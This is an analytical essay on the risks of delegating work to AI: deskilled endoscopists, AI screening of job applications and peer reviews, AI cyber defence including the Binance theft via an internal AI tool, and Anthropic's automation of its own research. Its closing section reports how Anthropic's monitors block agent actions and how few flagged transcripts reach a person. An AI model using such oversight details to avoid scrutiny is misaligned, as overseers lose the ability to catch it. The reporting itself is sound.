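Most people who own a calculator are slower at long division than their grandparents were, but this hardly matters, because a calculator is nearly always available and nearly always right, and its owner seldom needs to check it. Losing a skill does harm when the machine is unavailable, when it is wrong, or when someone has to judge its work.

How often the machine is absent can decide whether it is worth having. Suppose that deskilling caused the whole Polish drop, from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that AI raises detection to 34.1% when it is on, which is 20% above the old rate. If AI is on for a share *p* of colonoscopies, the average detection rate is

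34.1*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*)

The overall detection rate exceeds the old 28.4% when *p*, the share of colonoscopies done with AI, is above about 0.51. A clinic that used AI for every colonoscopy would find many more adenomas than before despite the deskilling, while one that used it for a third of them would find fewer. The Polish clinics did worse than this calculation predicts because their detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, so even using AI for every colonoscopy would not have restored the old average.

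Average performance is a suitable measure for colonoscopy because each failure affects one patient. Cockpit automation rarely fails, but when it does, hundreds of people may depend on what the crew does next. In this respect it resembles a levee, which lowers the expected loss but makes the worst flood more damaging. It therefore makes sense for airlines to pay for practice that pilots will almost never need.

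A programmer who approves AI-written code, as many now do at AI companies, must understand that code every day. A programmer who learned the job by having AI write everything may be unable to spot errors in the code, and no outage or alarm will reveal the problem.

None of these cases is maladaptation to AI in the strict sense, because the hazard did not come from AI. Clinics bought the software to prevent cancer, and the programmers and pupils wanted to finish their work. But the cases show that delegating a task can create dependence even when the delegation works well. They also show how much the choice of comparison matters. Compared with no help, GPT Base harmed pupils' exam results and GPT Tutor did not. GPT Base looks like a plain mistake when compared with GPT Tutor, which was just as feasible.

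The longer a skill takes to learn, the harder it is to undo delegating it. A programmer who skipped learning Trio could probably learn it in a few afternoons. Colonoscopy takes much longer. One study that Pedersen and colleagues cite estimated that adequate detection requires the experience of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. If a hospital lost its software, experienced doctors who had merely become inattentive could probably recover within weeks, but doctors who had never worked without it would need months or years, and the hospital would have to find somebody who still knew how to teach them.

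## Employers and reviewers who use AI to sort AI-written submissions

Many employers use AI to read job applications partly because applicants use it to write them. With a language model, an AI system that produces text, a person can tailor an application to a job in minutes. Scientific conferences face a similar problem with papers. Because AI causes part of the problem, delegating this reading to AI is closer to adaptation in the strict sense than what doctors, programmers and pilots do when they delegate work. The Polish clinics, for example, bought detection software for reasons other than their patients' use of AI.

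### More applications and more screening

Recruiters now process about 291 applications for each person they hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). The average job advertisement on Greenhouse, a platform for managing hiring, attracts about 254 applicants. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Fortune (2026) that job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to as many jobs as they like. AI isn't the only cause. In *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, Bagga and Mann (2026) argue that online job search had already made American firms choosier and kept vacancies open longer.

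Employers also use AI in hiring, but 82% of them are wary of candidates who use it, according to O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026). Axios reports that about 63% of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Many such figures come from companies that sell hiring software, and "using AI" can mean anything from drafting a job advertisement to rejecting applicants, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of its size.

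Applicants then respond to the screening. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Making It Easier to Apply for — and Harder to Find* reports that 49% of job seekers in a 2025 Greenhouse survey said they were applying for more jobs just to get past automated filters. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reports that others rewrite their CVs for the software that will read them. Chait calls this an "AI doom loop". Its strength is unknown. Calculating it with the feedback formula used for air conditioning would require knowing how many extra applications each round of screening provokes.

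The loop also makes applications less informative. A tailored letter used to suggest an able and interested applicant because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the website Freelancer.com and found that employers would pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. When they simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

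### Whether language models favour their own writing

An applicant who knows that a language model will read the application has good reason to let one write it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every CV, leaving the work history, education and skills unchanged. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

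After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had the largest gap, choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Models sometimes chose their own summary even when human judges preferred the human one.

The effect was smaller in a simulated hiring round, where human and AI versions of five people's CVs competed for four interviews. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. With a 60% advantage, they would get about 2.5 of the four interviews, compared with two if they had no advantage.

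These models date from 2024, and the paired test gave them only the summaries. Employers can also reduce the bias. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text, its preference fell from 82 to 61 points. When they combined its votes with those of two small models with little bias, the preference fell to 30.

A newer experiment tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, making 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators were given only the letters, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring writing models was about a point. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage of any writing model over the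 average was only 0.12 points. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than weaker ones on their CVs alone.

In the worst case, all the strong candidates used a small free model and all the weaker ones used a better-liked commercial one. About two of the 25 strong candidates then lost their places on the shortlist because of the choice of model, and about two more because of random variation in the scores.

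Together, the experiments suggest that applicants who write their own applications have the most to lose. The models in the second experiment also gave the highest scores to letters close in meaning to the job advertisement, and another model can easily write such letters.

### An example with hours

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. Each person writes ten applications by hand, spending half an hour on each, or five hours in all. Each employer gets 100 applications and spends three minutes reading each one, which also takes five hours. One applicant in ten gets a job.

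An AI tool then cuts the time per application to nine minutes. The first person to use it sends forty applications in six hours, one hour more than before. If every application has an equal chance, that person's chance of a job rises from 10% to about a third. Once everyone sends forty, each person's chance returns to 10%, but they all still spend the extra hour. If one person then went back to ten, their chance would fall to 2.5%.

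Each employer now gets 400 applications, which would take 20 hours to read. An AI screen reduces this to four hours, two for setting up and checking the system and two for reading its top forty. Suppose it also selects slightly weaker candidates than a human reader would, and the employer would spend six hours of staff time to avoid that. The total burden of screening is then equivalent to ten hours of staff time.

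| What applicants do | Cost to each applicant | Cost to an employer who reads everything | Cost to an employer who screens with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applications by hand | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Forty applications with AI | 6 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |

Applicants do best by using AI whatever employers do, and employers then do best by screening with AI. Both end up worse off than before. An employer's records would make it look better off, because they would show four hours of staff time instead of five but not the better candidate who never got an interview. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) presents a formal model of a similar arms race in the market for junior academic research jobs, where competition eliminates the gains from AI.

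But the result depends on how long each application takes. If each took less than 7.5 minutes, forty would take less time than ten did by hand, and applicants as a group would save time. A $20 tool that applies automatically could easily be that fast. The strongest applicants might still be worse off, because a good letter would no longer set them apart.

Employers lose only if the harm from the screen's poorer choices outweighs the one hour it saves compared with the original five hours. If the screen chose as well as a human, employers would gain from it even with 100 applications, and many would have bought it anyway. The example also assumes a fixed number of jobs. If extra applications helped fill vacancies that would otherwise stay empty, or led people to jobs that suited them better, applicants could gain from sending them.

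Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) found, in an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers, that writing help raised a person's chance of being hired by 8%. But people with and without help were in the same market, so some of that gain may have come at other applicants' expense, as it does for the first person to use AI in the example. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that AI had made cover letters less informative on Freelancer but had not detectably changed wages or the overall rate at which jobs were filled. That result is reassuring about the number of hires, but it doesn't show whether employers are hiring the right people.

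### The case for AI screening

Human screening was never a high standard. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than applicants with equivalent CVs and Black-sounding names. A tired recruiter with 291 applications may also reject many of them after reading for a few seconds.

The best evidence for using AI comes from interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer got more job offers, and more of them started work and stayed through the first months. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. An employer that can interview everyone this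 way relies less on CVs, so the experiment supports using AI to gather information about applicants more than using it to reject them based on their CVs.

AI can be biased too. Pagan and colleagues cite research in which language models searching CVs favoured names associated with white people and with women, and put Black men's names at the greatest disadvantage. A shared model can also spread one mistake across many employers, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to only one firm. The nine models in Pagan and colleagues' own experiment ranked candidates almost identically, so someone whom one model underrated would probably do badly with the others.

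In a survey reported by Axios, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. In the UK and Ireland, 89% of employers believe they have turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-written (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*).

Some applicants also leave when they learn that AI is involved. In an experiment with 4,562 job seekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that telling them AI would match them with employers reduced participation by about a quarter.

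AI screening probably protects employers well compared with reading every application by hand, and applicants are the most exposed to its errors. But an employer can't easily stop using it while applications keep arriving at this rate, even if its recruiters have kept all their skills.

### AI-written reviews of scientific papers

Conferences decide which papers to accept through peer review, in which researchers judge one another's work, usually without pay. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. AI probably contributed to this growth, but interest in the field has also grown.

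Many reviewers use AI on their own initiative. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A commercial detector had labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

That share is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran the same detector and one of its own on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. The first classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and the second only 5%. But the second classified another 61% as human reviews refined by AI, and both detectors classified fewer than half as purely human. They differ mainly in where they draw the line between AI-refined and AI-generated reviews.

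*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a separate estimate that the share of ICLR reviews identified as AI-generated rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 20% in 2025. The detector behind that estimate, described in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), correctly sorted all 320 reviews in its 2021 training set. A perfect score on training data is weak evidence that the detector was accurate on reviews from 2025, so the upward trend is easier to believe than the exact share.

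Baumann and colleagues found that AI-written reviews were slightly more similar to one another than other reviews were. This matters because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing things the first did not. AI reviewers' scores were also worse than human scores at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. This may be partly because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several scores reduces noise.

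The researchers also tested whether authors could tailor a paper to an AI reviewer. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without human help. This raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Some of the rewritten papers may have been clearer, which a human might also reward, but no one had done any new research.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful approach at AAAI. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The system checked each paper in stages, ran code to test its claims and searched for earlier work, then criticised and revised its draft review. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI did not replace any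 human reviewers.

Authors and committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor points and to contain errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The survey was voluntary and run by the team that built the system, so the true level of approval may be lower.

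The AI review gave no score, so authors had little to gain from tailoring papers to it. Only 14% of committee members said it changed their view of a paper, so it probably altered few decisions. The pilot kept every human reviewer, which preserved human review as a fallback but did little to relieve the shortage of reviewers. Some respondents feared that researchers would lose their reviewing skills if they came to rely on such tools.

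In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted a rule that let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish reviews, or could not use them at all. ICML used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who broke a no-AI promise. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, as a result. Baumann and colleagues call the policy impossible to enforce, but ICML did catch some offenders, though probably only the careless ones.

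ICLR, a large AI conference, allowed reviewers to write reviews with AI in 2026 and itself used language models to screen papers before review. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had prohibited AI for core reviewing tasks in 2025.

### Replies that need no more AI

In the hiring example, limiting applications would work better than screening them. If a job site allowed each person ten applications, applicants with AI would need only an hour and a half, and employers could read everything in five hours. Applicants would be better off than before AI, and employers would be no worse off if they could still tell which candidates were good. A single employer could not impose this limit alone, because it has to cover applications to all employers. Whether it would work as well in practice is untested.

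A small fee per application would do less. If everyone else sends forty applications, a person who sends forty instead of ten raises their chance of getting a job by 7.5 percentage points. At a dollar each, the extra thirty cost $30, which is worth paying for anyone who values the job at more than $400. The fee would mainly deter people who barely want the job or have little chance of getting it, and it would be hardest on people without an income.

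Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, randomly offered employers AI-written first drafts of job advertisements. Employers offered the drafts posted 19% more jobs but made no more hires, because the extra advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that charging 10 cents or a dollar per post might discourage such employers, but the experiment did not test this.

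Another option is to stop asking for material that has lost its value. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) show mathematically that when applicants differ enough in how easily they can polish an application, the best rule is close to choosing on qualifications and work history alone. Employers have little incentive to stop requiring a useless cover letter, since applicants do the work of writing it. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly and letting some of the others submit extra material.

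Their result assumes that skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can sometimes make differences in skill clearer. Choosing applicants by their work history also hurts newcomers, who have little of it. Qian and Yu cite a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation gives inexperienced applicants another chance.

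A work sample could serve as that assessment, but only if AI can't do it for the applicant. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that routine exercises stop distinguishing stronger candidates from weaker ones once AI can complete them, and that employers should test more creative work. Employers would have to keep changing such a test as AI improves, whereas a supervised, in-person exercise without AI should stay informative for longer.

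More than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in one survey said they had added an extra human interview, which slows hiring, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Ashby's data give some indirect support for spending more time on fewer people. Job seekers are half as likely to get a first interview as five years ago, but those who do are more likely to receive an offer than in 2021, according to Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications*. Recruiters' productivity has also recovered from its fall in 2022 and 2023. These figures describe people who reached an interview, so they cannot show how many good applicants the screens turned away.

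## AI defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks

A company that uses AI to catch hackers who use AI is protecting itself from a hazard that AI has made worse. Its motive is clearer than that of employers who buy AI screening, many of whom would have bought it even if applicants had never used AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of defence, which resembles a seawall more closely than any other common use of AI does. Like a seawall, it might also change how the people it protects behave.

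### More attacks through old weaknesses

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use programs that security specialists designed to test networks, and AI agents in these programs do much of the work. The agents are faster and more thorough than people, and attackers can run them cheaply using openly available models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

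Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI may have played a part in many of them, but the count covers unauthorised access of every kind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns against critical sectors around the world since at least October. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These sources count or describe attacks, so they are weak evidence of how much damage the attackers did.

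The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A digital key that somebody forgot to cancel might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. The agents are also easy to detect, though later ones may be less so. The NCSC can only assess attacks that somebody noticed, which limits its findings.

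If basic upkeep would stop nearly all of these attacks, an AI defence should be compared with upkeep, just as recycled wastewater was the alternative to compare with Melbourne's desalination plant. But upkeep is tedious, and a large company may have many thousands of machines and accounts to check. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing risk on vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for far too long, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AI could be the cheapest way to do this upkeep.

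### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defensive AI can check software for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and write fixes. It can also watch a network for intruders. A bank's computers may record millions of events a day, far more than its analysts can read, so software picks out unusual ones, such as an accountant's password being used in two countries at once. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and detecting threats among the main uses.

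The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated flaw-finding in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that DARPA had planted in the code, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and fixed 11. The average task cost about $152.

Stronger systems have since found far more flaws. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan writes that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone. An earlier Claude model had found 22, of which 14 were serious. Nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were, so many may be minor. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that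 runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026.

Using AI to find software flaws creates less dependence than building a seawall does, because a flaw that a developer has fixed stays fixed even if the AI that found it is no longer available. A developer who lost the tool would still slowly fall behind, since new code will contain new flaws.

Organisations still have to install the fixes. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers vulnerabilities faster than most organisations can deal with them, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. A published fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. A small hospital with equipment it can't easily update may therefore be less safe after software makers release fixes for a thousand flaws than before. Companies with good IT departments gain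 the most, and some of the risk moves to organisations without one, much as a flood wall around one district can push water into the next.

### Whether people are too slow

Companies have a stronger reason to delegate their response to attacks, because human defenders may be too slow. The NCSC estimates that attackers with AI can already cut the search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes. By the time an analyst has woken up to an alert, logged in and worked out what it means, the intruder may have taken the data. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations set their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review these actions afterwards.

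The British government's planned Cyber Shield would pair AI agents that probe for weaknesses with others that defend against attacks, across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that, under the plan, the agents would not necessarily need people to intervene. The owners of each network would control the agents. Fully autonomous repair, one of the plan's six functions, does not exist yet, and the National Cyber Security Centre has set no timeline.

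Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned against relying on such systems too soon. In the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or doesn't, but defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's view that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. DARPA's contest doesn't settle whether defenders can rely on such systems, because nobody's business depended on the code being patched.

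An invented example shows why both the FBI and Chismon can be right. Suppose attackers break into a company twice a year and need 20 minutes to do $1 million of damage, while the security team needs an hour to respond. The team stops neither attack, and the company loses $2 million a year. Software that isolates suspicious machines within a minute stops nine attacks in ten, which saves $1.8 million a year, but it also isolates a harmless machine about 50 times a year.

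The software is worth having if each false alarm costs less than $36,000. If each one costs $1,000 because an employee loses a laptop for the afternoon, 50 false alarms a year cost $50,000 and the software is well worth having. If each one costs $50,000 because it stops the system that takes customers' orders, they cost $2.5 million a year, which is more than the attacks did.

The NCSC's framework for judging which actions to automate covers each action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting off one laptop affects one person, and staff can reconnect it in minutes. But changing the rules for an entire network affects everyone, and if something goes wrong, staff may struggle to work out why. By these criteria, the FBI's recommendation mostly concerns small actions, although isolating a hospital's patient records would be a large one.

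More attacks also make it reasonable to delegate riskier actions to software. With ten break-ins a year instead of two, the software in the example saves $9 million, and the break-even cost of a false alarm rises to $180,000. The company might then sensibly let the software shut down the ordering system, even though the software is no more accurate than before. The chance of a serious accident would rise, but the company would still be better off on average than with a team that always arrived too late.

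### How thieves used Binance's own AI tool

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to thieves in late October 2026. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, the company said it had found no leak of the private keys that control its wallets, and that about $3 billion of the assets were frozen. It promised to cover all the losses, and by early November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds, according to AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026).

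Binance published a fuller account on 3 November, which Landymore (2026) summarises in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. The attack began in June, when a member of Binance's wallet development team tried to install an AI coding tool but downloaded tampered software instead. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they tricked another engineer with a fake job interview and a coding "assignment" that contained malicious software. In October they used that engineer's computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools.

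Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers Binance's internal AI tool the only new element of the hack. Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the tool helped the attackers reach two more engineers' computers on 20 October. In Segal's view, none of the other steps needed an AI model, and they included familiar failures such as an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal also called the hack the first large incident on public record in which attackers turned a company's own AI tools against it.

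Landymore's full headline blames the theft on "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from a plain description. That overstates AI's role in the first step, because an advertisement for almost any program could have been the bait. The internal AI tool mattered more because it let the attackers move from one computer to others. But they had already spent months on the theft and might have found another way.

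Binance's wider push to adopt AI may also have contributed to the theft. On 28 November its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during that year's push and would tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. It isn't clear whether the thieves used any of those permissions. If they did, the harm came partly from a change Binance made while adopting AI, much as houses built behind a levee add to the damage from a flood.

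Binance seems to have adopted AI to work faster rather than to protect itself, so the theft is not strictly maladaptation, but it is still a warning about defensive AI. A security agent that can patch servers and cancel passwords needs more power over a network than most office assistants do, so an attacker who took control of it could do more harm.

Segal's remedies are cheap and require no AI. One is to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, which keeps it away from the rest of an employee's computer. Another is for a company to promise not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview. Without that promise, anyone who was secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet. Segal's company sells a system that monitors video calls, but neither remedy depends on it.

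### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A defence can also cause a disaster without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system to catch intruders early, so the fault crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not start normally to receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

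Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these belonged disproportionately to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

AI did not cause CrowdStrike's 2024 failure, but the desire for speed contributed to it. The company sent updates of the kind that failed to all its customers at once, to protect them quickly from new threats. It has since released them in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. The last customers to receive an update now wait longer for protection, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Staged release was already feasible in 2024.

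The CrowdStrike failure shows that a successful defence can concentrate risk. Good security software attracts many customers, and each of them gains by choosing it, but a single mistake can then stop all of them at once. Nobody knows how many attacks CrowdStrike's software had stopped, so the failure doesn't show that its customers would have been safer without it.

### Permissions, suppliers and staff

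Some AI defences reduce risk, while others mainly replace the risk of many small break-ins with the risk of a rare, larger failure. Which of these happens depends partly on what the software may do without a person's approval. The FBI advises organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that each allow a single task. It also advises them to require a person's approval before an internal AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, can make payments, alter records or change settings. An attacker who deceived such a tool would then gain much less.

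These limits have to be part of the system. In guidance described by DIGIT, the NCSC recommends that organisations combine written instructions to an agent with technical controls, rather than rely on the instructions alone, and make a named person or group responsible for what the agent does. A person watching an agent can intervene only if they notice a problem in time, which is difficult when the agent acts in seconds. For high-risk actions, requiring approval in advance is safer, though slower.

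The number of suppliers matters too. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a defensive tool with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the tools fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year, and outside experts can probably help all the organisations affected. If everyone uses the same tool, most years will have no failures, but about once a century all 1,000 organisations will be hit together. The average is ten a year in both cases, but no country has enough experts to help 1,000 organisations at once.

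Using a variety of security tools has drawbacks. The best tool may be much better than the second best, and a company that runs two security programs on every computer adds a second program that can crash. Different brands may also depend on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, much as the models in Pagan and colleagues' hiring experiment ranked candidates almost identically.

Tuncdogan points out that a change in a supplier's policies, its prices or its government's export controls could also cut off access to a tool, even if the tool has no technical fault. This matters especially for countries that don't build their own. Tuncdogan suggests that Britain build a platform that can switch between models, using the best commercial ones for ordinary work and keeping secret material on models under domestic control. Such a platform would probably be worse at some tasks, but it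 would give the country some protection if a supplier withdrew.

People are harder to keep in reserve. Tuncdogan acknowledges that human experts can't simply replace tools that find flaws on this scale. They may not need to at once, because losing such a tool for a month mostly delays repairs. Losing software that stops intruders from spreading is more urgent, and the staff who take over must already know which machines matter most, how to disconnect them and how to restore them from backups. It is not known whether security staff lose these skills when AI handles routine incidents, but the evidence from endoscopists and pilots suggests that their attention could fade before their knowledge does.

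A company that loses its AI defence is worse off than if it had never had one only if it has changed something else in the meantime, such as cutting its security team or leaving known flaws unfixed. The same is true of air conditioning in a blackout. Some companies may make such changes before they have any AI defence. Chismon warned organisations not to wait for AI agents to protect them. Developers in Jakarta take a similar risk when they build by the sea because they expect a wall.

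A company can test whether its staff could cope without an AI defence tool by switching the tool off for a day in a copy of its network and having them handle a mock intrusion. During the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, airline staff at some Indian airports had to switch to handwritten boarding passes without a rehearsal.

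## AI companies that hand research and checking to AI

Anthropic would find it much harder to rehearse a day without AI than a company testing its security staff would, because Anthropic's Claude models write most of its code and do part of the checking. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Other developers have similar plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

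### More code and faster research

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator to sell shares to the public. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing each line. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections.

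Claude also helps run experiments, prepare training data, evaluate new models, audit their safety and review code. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" because each version of Claude helps build the next.

Forty-five times as much code does not mean 45 times as much research. Suppose researchers used to spend a share *c* of their time on code, and AI makes that part *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Their work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

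1/((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

If coding is half of the work (*c* = 0.5) and AI makes it 45 times faster (*s* = 45), the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.96. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because somebody still has to decide what to try and work out what the results mean. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a related argument about an earlier Anthropic figure. He added that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

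METR staff studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews. According to Globaia's summary, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with METR's estimate, since 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.8.

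Outsiders can't follow much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other AI developers.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Its best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

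IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 to AL5, devised by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "led". At AL5, AI works with no people involved, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

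Claude was therefore rating its own contribution. In the hiring experiment by Xu and colleagues, language models preferred their own writing, and a similar bias could inflate the 26%. The share also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks. The rise since February is more informative because, if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant bias could not have produced it.

"Supervise" could mean reading every line of the result or glancing at a summary. Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of what happens when nobody is watching an agent. One automated system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or more than 20,000. Another system examines transcripts, the records of what agents have done, and flags about 100,000 a week for further review. About 50 of these, the highest-priority ones,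 go to a person.

Anthropic also reports that it flags between one and two in every thousand agent activities. If these are the same flags, its agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and this system sends about one transcript in every one or two million to a person. These figures don't include the agent work that engineers look at themselves, which is presumably much of what their own agents do.

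### Why the checking goes to AI too

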